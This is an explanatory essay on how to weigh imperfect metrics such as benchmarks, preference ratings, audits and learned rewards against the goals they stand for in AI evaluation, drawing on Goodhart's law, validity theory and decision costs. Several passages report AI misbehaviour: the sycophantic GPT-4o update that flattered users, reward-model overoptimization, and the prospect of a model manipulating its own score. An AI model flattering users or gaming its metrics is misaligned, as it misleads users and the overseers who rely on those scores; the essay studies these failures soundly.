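# How to weigh imperfect metrics against the goals they stand for in AI evaluation

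## Metrics, goals and the weight a metric is given

People who build, buy or regulate artificial intelligence (AI) systems have to decide which version to release, which product to buy or which system to keep off the market. They would like to base these decisions on whether a system helps people at work, or whether it will do harm once millions of people use it. Evidence on such questions is scarce, and much of it arrives after the decision. So they rely on what they can measure in time, mostly test scores, ratings and audit results. The goal is what the decision-maker cares about, whether or not anyone can measure it. A proxy metric, or proxy, is a measured quantity that stands in for a goal that nobody measures, or that can be measured only too late or too roughly. The weight of a metric is how much it counts in the decision.

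Software development shows the gap between a proxy and its goal unusually clearly because programmers leave a record at every stage of their work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. Their main measure was the commit, a set of changes saved to a project. Tools that complete code as the developer types raised commits by about 40%. Agents that write code alongside the developer brought the total rise to about 140%, and agents that work alone brought it to 180%. Releases, the packaged versions of a program, rose by only 30%.

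That pair of numbers overstates the gap a little. Agents that work alone cannot release software, so the study has no estimate of their effect on releases, and the like-for-like comparison is about 140% more commits against 30% more releases. The gap is wider for cruder measures. Agents working alongside the developer raised lines of code by 741%, commits by 109% and releases by 20%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the smaller rise in releases to human bottlenecks, because somebody still has to review the code and decide to ship it, and more code is a poor substitute for that effort. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports Demirer's view that people still do some of these steps because AI does them badly. Wordy AI-written code may also inflate line counts, though it should not inflate releases.

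A manager who wants shipped software probably can't measure it by counting commits and dividing by five, because the relationship between commits and releases seems to vary by tool. Developers who took up Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, made 199% more commits and 29% more releases. For OpenAI's Codex, working alongside the developer, the increases were 94% and 0.2%, and the second is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Some of the difference may come from who adopts which tool. Releases are also a proxy if the goal is software that people use. New apps on Apple's store rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to roughly 100,000 by April 2026, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise there or on Google's or Chrome's store.

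*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) has a convenient notation. Let s be a possible state of the world, such as one in which a company releases a particular model. G(s) is a number for how well that state serves the goal, and M(s) is the metric's value in that state. The decision-maker cannot see G(s), so they act on M(s). In the simplest case, they accept any s for which M(s) ≥ c, where c is a threshold. With several metrics, they can rank the options by a sum such as w₁M₁ + w₂M₂, where the w's are the weights. A metric can also have weight without a formula, as when failing one test is enough to stop a release whatever the other scores are.

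### Proxies for AI systems

The most familiar proxy is the benchmark score, which measures how well a model does on a fixed set of tasks and stands in for its ability at real work. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, runs a benchmark of long tasks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's models, could work for "at least" 16 hours, near the upper limit of what METR could measure. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports that most benchmarks reach such a limit within years or even months, so it combines many of them on a single scale. Anthropic also acknowledges that no public benchmark can show how much AI is speeding up AI development, so it uses internal evidence for that question.

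Human preference ratings come from people who compare answers. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors see two models' replies to the same question and vote for one, and a statistical model turns the votes into a ranking. The ranking stands for a goal something like usefulness to the public, or at least to those who vote.

An audit metric is a figure that inspectors produce by probing a system, such as the share of dangerous requests it complies with. Developers and outside testers get such figures from red teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses. The goal is safety after release, against attackers who may be more patient than the testers.

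A learned reward is a score from a second model, which developers train to imitate human judgments of answers. It is little known but important, because developers use it to train the main model, which changes step by step toward answers that the reward model scores higher.

Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, differs from the other metrics because it measures an input. Regulators can use it as a proxy for how capable, and therefore how dangerous, a model may be. Barnett (2025) describes proposals for thresholds above which developers would have to report their training runs, accept monitoring or even stop. But better algorithms also increase capability, so a fixed threshold corresponds to a more capable model each year.

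### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The best-known warning about proxies comes from monetary policy. Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, found in 1970 that the amount of money people held bore a fairly stable relation to incomes and interest rates. The Bank used this work to argue that it could drop its direct limits on lending and rely on interest rates instead. Within a couple of years the relation had broken down for £M3, a broad measure of money that includes interest-bearing deposits. Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, attributes much of this to the change of policy itself, which led banks to compete for deposits by offering ever better rates (critics blamed loose monetary policy). The relation held for M1, a narrower measure. Goodhart noticed that in most developed countries the relation broke down most for whichever measure the central bank had chosen as its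 indicator.

Charles Goodhart first stated his law in what he calls a "jocular footnote" for a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in July 1975. He wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The best-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997. Her version makes a stronger claim because it drops "tend to".

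The sequel is less famous but more relevant to how much weight a metric should get. Margaret Thatcher's government took office in 1979, soon reaffirmed a target for £M3, and in 1980 made it the centrepiece of its financial strategy. The Bank, Goodhart among others, warned that the link between £M3 and national income was "not sufficiently reliable for the weight being placed upon it". In June 1980, after the removal of a control on bank deposits, £M3 jumped by nearly 5% in one month, more than double the Bank's forecast. It kept growing fast for years, but the surge in incomes that this seemed to predict never came. Goodhart had objected to how much weight the figure was given, but he had not wanted to discard it. He opposed running policy on a monetary target alone, and saw some use in publishing a forecast of the money supply as a guide.

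Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, had reached a similar law by studying social programmes. He presented a version of *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) in Hungary in May 1974, a year before Goodhart's footnote. Under Campbell's law, the more officials use a number to make social decisions, the more pressure people come under to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it should monitor. In one of his examples, a teaching scheme in Texarkana, in the United States, paid contractors according to their pupils' gains on an achievement test, and the contractors taught the answers to test items. Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. He thought that achievement tests may well be valuable indicators when teachers aim at general competence, but that they lose this value once the score becomes the aim. If so, deciding how far to trust a metric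 requires studying what people do with it as well as the metric itself.

### Four ways the link breaks

Both laws describe a result and leave the cause open. Manheim and Garrabrant separate four mechanisms, which often occur together.

Noise in a metric is enough to cause regressional Goodhart. In a simple model, the metric is the goal plus a random error, M = G + error, so choosing the highest M selects partly for a high G and partly for a lucky error. Chatbot Arena, for example, lets some developers test several versions of a model in private and publish only the one they prefer. In the simulations of *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points, and experiments on the real site showed that testing several versions can raise the best score even when the versions are identical.

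Sources disagree about how serious this is. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as the easiest form to beat ("just use Bayes!"), because a decision-maker who knows the size of the noise can mark high scores down. If the goal and the error vary equally, a system 10 points above average on M is probably about 5 points above average on G. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that nobody can avoid the effect. The two views are compatible, because the correction fixes the forecast but leaves the ranking unchanged if every candidate's score is equally noisy, so the decision-maker still picks the same system. The shape of the error also matters. According to *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), if the error has a thick enough tail, higher M goes with lower G among the top scorers.

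Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection for high M reaches a region where the old relation between M and G no longer holds. Sometimes the metric stops measuring accurately at the extremes, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds beyond its design limit, or when a benchmark's hardest tasks are too easy for the best models. In other cases the relation was only an approximation that fitted ordinary examples. For instance, a reward model learns from human judgments of ordinary answers, and hard training against it can produce answers unlike any that the judges saw. This breakdown is harder to foresee than plain noise because past data contain little sign of it.

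In causal Goodhart, the decision-maker's intervention breaks the link between the metric and the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example in which longer answers tend to be better because informative answers run long. A reward model may then learn to score length, and training against it yields longer answers that are no better. Similarly, a manager who ordered programmers to commit more often would get the same work in smaller pieces. Demirer and colleagues looked for this in their data and did not find it, as the average number of lines per commit had not fallen.

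Adversarial Goodhart involves a second party with aims of its own. Examples are the Texarkana contractors and a developer who uses private testing to exploit statistical noise and climb the Arena ranking. The second party may also be the AI system, if it works out how to manipulate its own score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* left this case out because the models in its 2022 experiments were too weak for such strategies, and cautioned that its results might not hold for models capable of them.

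### Zero weight and equal weight

Leaving out a doubtful metric gives it a weight of zero, which amounts to a bet that it would add nothing to the other evidence. The decision still goes ahead, based on the remaining evidence.

Adding a metric reduces the influence of the existing ones, even if nobody intends it, because weights are relative. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an example from April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, made it more sycophantic (flattering users and agreeing with them too readily). In training, OpenAI scores a model's answers with several reward signals, and their relative weights shape how the model behaves. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which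 had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI made its second mistake at the launch. The new version scored well on the standard tests, and users in small trials seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought it felt slightly off. None of the pre-launch tests tracked sycophancy, so OpenAI had no score for it to weigh against the favourable results. It launched the update on April 25 and began to withdraw it three days later. It has since promised to let proxy measurements and qualitative doubts block a launch even when user trials look good.

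This is a single case, judged in hindsight. The testers' unease presumably deserved some weight, but OpenAI does not report how often they had felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine, so nobody can tell how much.

Weighting metrics equally is still a choice of weights, and often an odd one. For example, the agents that work alongside developers have effects of 741% on lines of code, 109% on commits and 20% on releases, which average 290%. About 85% of that average comes from lines of code, the measure most open to inflation by wordy code. Putting the metrics on a common scale first would help, but the choice of scale also sets the weights.

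The choice of which tests to include also affects how much weight each goal gets. Suppose system A scores 90 on each of three coding tests and 60 on a safety test, while system B scores 80 on each coding test and 84 on safety. A wins by 82.5 to 81 if the four tests count equally, but B wins by 82 to 75 if the two goals, coding and safety, count equally. Averaging the four tests gives coding three-quarters of the weight, perhaps only because coding tests are easier to write.

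## Stating the decision and the cost of each error

Whether coding tests should make up three-quarters of an average depends on what someone will use the result to decide. A team choosing which of two prototypes to work on next can accept a lopsided average because it will test again in a month. A hospital deciding whether to use a system with patients has to know whether a safety score of 84 is good enough, and knowing that another system scored 60 doesn't help. Evaluators can't set the weights until they have named the decision and worked out what harm a mistake would do.

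### Compass and certificate

In *Compass and certificate*, Koyejo distinguishes two uses of a benchmark. As a compass, it shows which of several models is better or whether the latest change helped, and as a certificate, it shows that a system is good enough to allow. Koyejo thinks the distinction explains a stale argument. Policy researchers complain that a score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, certifies almost nothing about fitness for real use. Machine-learning researchers reply that benchmarks have driven a decade of progress. Both can be right, because a benchmark can help researchers compare and improve models without certifying that any of them is fit for use.

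The idea is older than AI benchmarks. In 1967 Michael Scriven, a founder of evaluation as an academic discipline, separated formative evaluation, done during development to improve something, from summative evaluation, done to judge the result. He was arguing with Lee Cronbach, who thought evaluating a school course did more good while it could still be changed than once it was on the market. *Revisiting and Expanding Scriven's Fallacies About Formative and Summative Evaluation* (Clinton and Hattie, 2024) repeats Bob Stake's analogy, in which the cook tasting the soup is formative and the guests tasting it is summative. It also describes Scriven's dismay when other writers began to speak of formative and summative tests. Any test can serve either purpose, so the terms describe how a test is used.

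Problems start when people use a number meant for one purpose for the other without new evidence. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), by Koyejo and three co-authors, gives the example of GPQA, a respected benchmark of science questions. People often cite GPQA scores to support inflated claims about a model's ability to reason. The brief warns that people already make decisions about regulation, funding and deployment based on such interpretations.

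### When the order of models can be trusted

The classic evidence that a benchmark can be useful for comparing models but unreliable for certifying how well they perform comes from image recognition. By 2019, researchers had been competing on the same test images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, for almost ten years. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues made a new test set of 10,000 images by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They took photographs with similar upload dates from the same website and gave paid online workers the original labelling instructions. Then they tested a decade's worth of models on the new images.

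Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new images, with the best model going from 83% to 72%. The order of the models hardly changed. The top model dropped to third, the fourth rose to first, and AlexNet, an early neural network, came 64th both times. A straight line fits the results well, with new accuracy equal to 1.11 times the old accuracy minus 20.2 points, so a 5-point lead on the old images became about 5.5 points on the new ones. A buyer who required 75% accuracy would have accepted the best models on the old test and rejected every model on the new one, but one choosing the better of two clearly separated models would nearly always have picked the same model on either test.

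Recht and colleagues concluded that scores fell because the new images were slightly harder. They could recover the original scores almost exactly by keeping only the easiest of their candidate images, so the level depended on small choices about which photographs to include. If the cause had been overfitting, meaning that developers had tuned their models to the particular images in the old test, later models should have lost the most because they had been through more rounds of tuning. They tended to lose slightly less. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, draws the lesson that making small improvements on the old test was seemingly the best way to do well on the new one.

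That lesson holds for a fresh test from the same source, taken by models that had all prepared in similar ways. Language models differ more in their preparation. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) examines training a model on the kind of question a test contains, without showing it the actual questions, which the researchers don't regard as cheating. They compared 56 models on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems. For the same amount of training compute, models from after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher than older ones on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. When the researchers gave every model the same extra training for each task, both gaps shrank to about half a point.

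Much of the newer models' lead on MMLU came from its multiple-choice format. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues stopped listing the four options and instead checked which answer the model assigned the highest probability, the lead fell from about 7 points to less than 1. The newer models were better at multiple choice but did not necessarily have more knowledge. Extra training also changed the ranking of model families. Qwen 1.5 looked clearly better than Llama 2 and Pythia before this training, but no better afterwards.

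*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a smaller example of this. Training models on Chatbot Arena data raised their scores on Arena-style comparisons, while their MMLU scores stayed between 64.4% and 66.5%.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, measured how much unequal preparation for tests changes model rankings. They ranked 61 models on each of 24 benchmarks and compared the rankings by Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of models and 0 when they agree on half the pairs. The average tau was 0.52 for the models as released, which means two benchmarks disagreed on about one pair in four. After equal preparation for each test, the average rose to 0.76, or disagreement on about one pair in eight.

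The choice between the two rankings depends on the decision. A company that will train the model further for its own work should look at scores after equal preparation, while one that will use the model as is should look at the raw scores. Equal preparation also has a weakness. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports that on reasoning tasks the same model can do much better or worse depending on which training data the evaluator picks. Some benchmarks provide little basis for ranking models at all. Koyejo cites 2026 research in which close to half of widely used benchmarks no longer separated the leading models.

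### How practitioners use scores

People who work with benchmarks seem to know much of this already. For *More than Marketing?* (2024), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the United States, including academics, engineers, policy researchers and a nurse. All of them used benchmarks to compare models, but they differed over which actions a better score justified.

For researchers, a better score was usually enough. One doctoral student said the goal in academia was "to just push the number higher". People in product and policy work wanted to know whether a model was good enough, and they could seldom tell from benchmarks. A software developer had "never seen someone launch or not launch" because of a benchmark. An AI engineer gave the example of models that score 70% to 80% on a legal benchmark. A law firm can't tell from these scores whether to rely on the models or wait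 for 95%, and the answer may change if human lawyers score 60%.

Low scores affected decisions more than high ones did. A bad result could lead a team to look for a bug, or could end a project, while a good result did not guarantee a launch. This is a sensible way to weight a test that covers only part of what can go wrong, because a failure points to a definite fault, but a system that passes may still have faults the test doesn't cover.

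Nineteen people's descriptions of their own habits are weak evidence, and few of them had decided against using benchmarks. Practice may also be less careful than the quotations suggest, since Hardy and colleagues tagged ten interview passages as describing a decision based directly on a benchmark result.

### Writing down the costs

How strong the evidence for a decision must be depends on what happens if the decision is wrong. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Rudner compared the claim that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a poison with the claim that a batch of belt buckles is sound. No test can make either claim certain, but we demand more confidence about the drug because a mistake could kill someone.

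For a release decision, the reasoning fits in one line of algebra. Suppose that releasing a system brings a benefit B if it is safe and a harm H if it is unsafe, in the same units, and that holding it back brings nothing. Let p be the probability that it is unsafe. The expected value of release is then

(1 − p)B − pH,

which is positive only while p is below B/(B + H). If the harm would be 30 times the benefit, the break-even probability is 1/31, or about 3.2%. If harm and benefit are equal, it is 50%. Choosing between two prototypes is usually close to the 50% case, since picking the wrong one costs about the same either way. Even a weak metric can then deserve to settle the matter.

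The same arithmetic applies in medicine. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* describes a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. That threshold implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as a needless biopsy, since 1/(1 + 4) is 20%. Like the biopsy, holding back an AI system is a precaution that has a downside if the danger turns out not to be there.

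The biopsy example also shows how to get H/B from someone who can't put a value on H. An evaluator can ask for the highest risk, p, at which they would still release, and calculate H/B as (1 − p)/p. A manager whose limit is 1% is treating the harm as 99 times the benefit. If the same manager says elsewhere that it is about ten times, one of the two answers needs revising. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, suggest labelling the axis for this threshold "preference". That seems right, because the threshold comes from the person deciding and testing can't reveal it.

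Once we know the break-even probability, we can work out how much a metric should affect the decision. Suppose a system has a 5% chance of being unsafe, and an audit passes 90% of safe systems and 30% of unsafe ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the system is unsafe falls to 1.7% if it passes and rises to 27% if it fails.

| Harm relative to benefit | Break-even risk | If the system passes (1.7% risk) | If it fails (27% risk) |
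|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | Release | Release |
| 30 times | 3.2% | Release | Hold back |
| 99 times | 1% | Hold back | Hold back |

The audit is equally accurate in every row. It decides the matter when the harm is 30 times the benefit, and in the other two cases it changes nothing, so its weight might as well be zero. (In practice p is uncertain too, which complicates the choice.)

B and H also depend on the alternative to releasing now. If that alternative is a month's delay rather than never releasing, waiting loses only a month of the benefit. Suppose the benefit would arrive evenly over two years, the harm is still 30 times the total benefit, and another month of testing would certainly expose any fault. Releasing today then risks 30B to gain B/24, and the break-even falls from 3.2% to about 0.14%. Real tests can miss faults, so the true figure would be higher. Even so, a team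 that considers only whether to release may accept a risk it would refuse if it compared releasing now with releasing next month.

Some philosophers of science would have the evaluator report the probability and leave others to decide whether it is low enough. Rudner replied that stating a probability already means accepting the claim that the probability is p, which also requires a judgment about how much evidence is enough. This may not persuade everyone, since an evaluator can report a range. But an evaluator who publishes a pass mark has made a judgment about how bad each kind of error would be, even if no one wrote it down.

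### Who pays for each mistake

The person deciding often bears only part of the loss from an error. As Koyejo observes, a developer who misreads a compass usually loses a training cycle. When an unfit system gets its certificate, the people harmed usually had no part in the measurement. Suppose H is 30 times B, and a developer would receive all of B but bear only a tenth of H. The developer's break-even risk is 1/(1 + 3), or 25%, compared with 3.2% for everyone taken together. The developer could therefore be honest about the test results and still release a system that society would want held back.

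The opposite mistake, holding back a safe system, hurts the developer and the people the system would have helped. Those people may never learn what they missed, so a regulator who expects blame for visible harm but not for lost benefits may be too strict.

Koyejo argues that developers can work with a rough signal, even a partly gamed one, because mistakes in development do little harm. Scriven was stricter, and Clinton and Hattie quote his warning that less rigorous formative evaluation is likely to send a project in the wrong direction. The harm depends largely on the kind of error. Random noise in one comparison matters little, and the next test may correct it. But if a metric always favours long answers, for example, it will push the model the same way in every round, and the errors will add up.

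Product teams also have the advantage of being able to try a system before committing to it. With the same 5% risk, and harm at 30 times the benefit, releasing to everyone at once has an expected value of −0.55B. Suppose instead that the team releases to 1% of users first, that harm grows in proportion to the number of users, and that this pilot reliably shows whether the system is safe. The pilot has an expected loss of about 0.006B, and 95% of the time the team can go on to release to everyone else. The whole plan is worth about 0.9B. But not every fault shows up in a pilot, as OpenAI found with the sycophantic GPT-4o.

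A regulator has less room to experiment than a product team. It can demand standardised public evidence before release, or it can act afterwards through monitoring, audits, recalls and liability, when some of the harm may already have happened. Developers will also work to meet whatever threshold it writes into a rule. Koyejo therefore thinks regulators need stronger evidence, or else ways to keep a release controlled and reversible. A regulator can get some of the value of a pilot by first approving a system for a limited group of users and keeping the power to stop there.

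## Measuring how well a metric tracks its goal

The audit in the worked example was useful only because we assumed that it passes 90% of safe systems and 30% of unsafe ones. For most real tests of AI systems, nobody has measured those two rates, so evaluators have to rely on indirect evidence that the score is related to the goal. Collecting that evidence can take anywhere from an afternoon of computing to years.

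Psychologists have worked on this problem longest because they too measure things that nobody can observe directly. Construct validity, a term that goes back to a 1955 paper by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, is the degree to which a test measures the concept that its users say it measures. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) uses a depression questionnaire as an example. Researchers can't observe depression directly, so they have to check whether the questionnaire's scores behave as a measure of depression should. The psychologist Samuel Messick held that researchers validate an interpretation of a score and not the test itself, so the same score can be good evidence for one claim and worthless for another.

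AI researchers often don't measure how well a metric tracks its goal. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models at leading conferences. Just over half of the papers (53.4%) gave any evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are rough, because when two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Still, a great many papers would have to be miscoded for the true share using uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to be a majority. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review.

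### Reliability and the test setup

A metric is reliable if it gives the same system about the same score each time. If one system's repeated scores differ as much as the scores of the different systems being compared, that counts against the metric.

The research organisation Epoch AI runs benchmarks independently of model developers. Its *Why benchmarking is hard* describes an experiment on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 science questions. With different prompts and settings, one open model's average score ranged from 74% to 80%. That range is no wider than Epoch AI sees when it repeats the test unchanged, and it is about what we should expect from so few questions. If the 198 are a random sample of possible questions, a score of 77% has a standard error of √(0.77 × 0.23 / 198), or 3 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 71% to 83%.

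An agent's score depends on both the model and its scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects, switching the scaffold made a difference of up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model. An open model's score can also depend on which company hosts it. Epoch AI found that some hosts cut answers short or returned errors, and it counted the errors as wrong answers.

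Repeating a test averages out luck, but it doesn't correct a setup that favours the same model every time. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the same Claude model solved 6 percentage points more tasks on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark for agents, with no limit on memory and processing power than with the strictest of the six settings tested. Raising the limit to as much as three times the recommended resources mostly prevented crashes and barely changed the score, because most of the attempts that crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, the agent could use methods that had previously exceeded the limits, such as installing large software packages where a leaner program would have done.

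Tight limits therefore favour economical programming, and generous limits favour agents that can exploit a big machine. The evaluator has to choose between these based on the goal, and more repetitions won't settle the choice. Anthropic, which rigorously tested only its own models, recommends scepticism about leads of less than 3 points on such benchmarks unless the setups match. Many comparisons fail that standard. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) points out that the top models' scores can bunch together well below the maximum, so a benchmark may be unable to separate them even though higher scores are possible.

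When answers can't be checked automatically, people or other models have to judge them, and the judges need to agree. Raw agreement can mislead, because two judges who each pass 90% of answers at random will agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Statistics such as Krippendorff's alpha correct for this by setting chance agreement at 0 and perfect agreement at 1. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, surveyed 55 papers on evaluating agents and found that 26 reported no such statistic, though Caban picked the papers to cover known problems, so they may not be typical. Caban would require an alpha of at least 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for safety scores and 0.80 for scores that decide whether a system can be deployed. It makes sense to require more agreement when errors do more harm, but the exact figures are conventions.

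A task can be bad even if its scores agree perfectly. Caban mentions an agent that did nothing and still passed 38% of a set of airline-booking tasks. It would presumably pass the same ones every time, and everyone who applied the scoring rules would agree that it had.

### Content coverage

Content validity is the degree to which a test's tasks represent all the important parts of the goal. To check it, an evaluator lists those parts and counts the tasks that cover each. A metric does worse on this check if an important part has no tasks or if one part makes up a far larger share of the test than of the goal. The Beck Depression Inventory, the questionnaire that Alaa and colleagues discuss, went through such a check in 1982. It covered six of the nine official criteria for depression well and two partly, and it left out agitation.

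Alaa and colleagues did something similar for MedQA, a popular benchmark of questions from the US medical licensing exam. They sorted its questions, and doctors' notes from a large academic hospital, into 15 kinds of clinical situation. MedQA covered a good range of them but had too much diagnosis and too little treatment. The real notes also mentioned many more medical concepts per patient, often with no bearing on the decision. Part of a doctor's job is to work out which details matter, which the question writers have already done for the exam candidate.

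The gaps are larger for some of the dangers that worry regulators. Caban cites an analysis that matched 194,955 benchmark questions with the model capabilities listed for the EU's AI Act. Of the coverage relevant to the Act, about 62% concerned the tendency to make things up and 31% concerned reliable performance. No question in the public benchmarks dealt with evading human oversight, self-replication or developing AI autonomously. A regulator who averaged these benchmarks would give those capabilities zero weight, no matter how carefully they set the other weights.

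Convenience explains some of this. In 12% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, all the tasks came from data that was easy to get, and in another 27%, some did. They give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam. Because students take it without calculators, the exam uses numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a good score doesn't show that a model can handle larger numbers, which are hard for language models.

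An evaluator also needs an agreed list of what the goal contains. Medicine has detailed catalogues of diseases, drugs and procedures, but safety has nothing comparable. Most of the papers in the review defined what they were measuring, but the reviewers judged nearly half of those definitions contested, including that of "harmlessness".

### Agreement with other tests

A metric has convergent validity if it agrees with other measures of the same thing, and discriminant validity if it agrees less with measures of different things. For example, if a test of social bias ranks models similarly to reasoning tests but not to other bias tests, that is strong evidence against using it to measure bias.

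Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, found a case of this. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities and 39 for safety, and labelled each benchmark with the concept its creators set out to measure. They dropped eight benchmarks, four because they no longer separated the models and four because the required answer format distorted the results. They compared the model rankings on the remaining 48 by Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other.

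BBQ is a widely used bias benchmark. In one of its questions, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might answer John because it is biased or because it reasons badly. On average, BBQ accuracy's correlation with reasoning benchmarks was 0.15 higher than its correlation with other bias benchmarks (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). Companies that release a model often report BBQ accuracy as their only bias result. A buyer who uses it to measure fairness may mostly be counting the model's reasoning ability a second time.

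On refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, two tests of the same concept often had a correlation near or below zero. Capability tests agreed well with each other, but even when they were meant to measure different concepts. A reasoning test agreed with a knowledge test about as closely as with another reasoning test. The scoring method also mattered more than it should. When Desai and colleagues predicted how closely two benchmarks would agree, a shared score format had a coefficient of 0.275 and a shared concept only 0.138. When they instead grouped benchmarks only by whether a language model was the judge, a shared concept no longer helped predict agreement. Two safety tests may therefore agree because the same sort of judge marked both.

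This doesn't prove that the safety tests are bad, because safety may consist of several properties that needn't go together. The APGAR score for newborn babies, for example, adds up five separate signs, and doctors don't expect all five to correlate. The capability results needn't reflect bad tests either, because Desai and colleagues did not remove the effect of general ability, and strong models tend to do well at everything. The method does seem to work where concepts are clearly distinct. Researchers designed over-refusal tests to catch models that turn down harmless requests, a fault that ordinary refusal tests miss. Models that scored higher on refusal tended to score lower on over-refusal, as the designers would have expected.

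General ability is also the main difficulty with economic benchmarks, which imitate paid work. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) asked whether four of these benchmarks measure anything separate from general ability. The data were the scores of 96 model configurations on 12 benchmarks from a public leaderboard, with one model at two reasoning settings counted as two configurations. Two standard approaches gave opposite answers.

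One approach was factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities that could explain the correlations between tests. A single factor was enough, since a second accounted for much less variation than random data of the same size could produce. By the rule Zhu had fixed in advance, the economic benchmarks had no factor of their own. For the other approach, Zhu hid the scores on one economic benchmark at a time and predicted them from the remaining 11 benchmarks. Predictions from three factors explained 81% of the variation, compared with 77% for predictions from the plain average, and the gain was too consistent to be chance.

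The two answers can both be right. With only 96 configurations, the first approach can detect a separate factor only if it is large, while the second can pick up a small improvement in prediction, which is what it found. The improvement held for the linear methods, which fitted best, but the plain average did better with methods based on decision trees. The improvement was also about as large for the eight other benchmarks, so it isn't evidence that economic benchmarks are special. For most purposes, a buyer would lose little by looking only at the average.

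In Zhu's results, release date alone accounted for about half the variation in the main factor. Newer models do better at nearly everything, so almost any two metrics will correlate across several years of models, even if they have nothing else in common. Someone choosing between this month's models should check whether the metric still tracks the goal among models of the same age.

Both of Zhu's approaches also use only leaderboard data, so a benchmark could pass them and still not show how well a model does a job.

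### Predicting the outcome

Predictive validity is the degree to which a score predicts a later outcome that matters. It is the most direct evidence that a metric tracks its goal, but also the hardest to get, because somebody has to measure the outcome. If systems with higher scores do no better on that outcome, this outweighs any strengths in the metric's design.

Alaa and colleagues tried this for MedQA. They matched each exam question with ten real patients whose doctors had recorded the same drug or diagnosis in their plans, then tested seven models on both the questions and the patient cases. The first three columns of figures below are theirs, and the last is an approximate calculation from those three.

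| Model | MedQA questions right | Patient cases right | Cases right where the model got the exam question right | Cases right where it got the question wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% | 9% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% | 26% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% | 18% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% | 41% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% | 19% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% | 39% |
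| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% | 11% |

Llama 3 ranked sixth on the exam but first on the real patient notes. GPT-4 ranked second on the exam and sixth on the notes, perhaps partly because it often gave no answer to them. The correlation between the two scores across these seven models is about −0.06, which is close to zero, although Alaa and colleagues call it modest. With so few models, the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.8 to 0.7, so the data can't rule out a strong relationship in either direction.

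They also conclude that answering an exam question correctly hardly improves a model's odds of getting the matching patient case right, because the figures in the third column are not much higher than those in the second. That comparison understates how informative MedQA is, since the second column already includes the cases in the third. Comparing the last two columns is fairer. JSL MedLlama got 49% of cases right where it had answered the exam question correctly and about 18% where it hadn't. For most of these models, the exam seems to give some idea of which cases they can handle, but it failed to show which model was best, which a hospital choosing between them would want to know.

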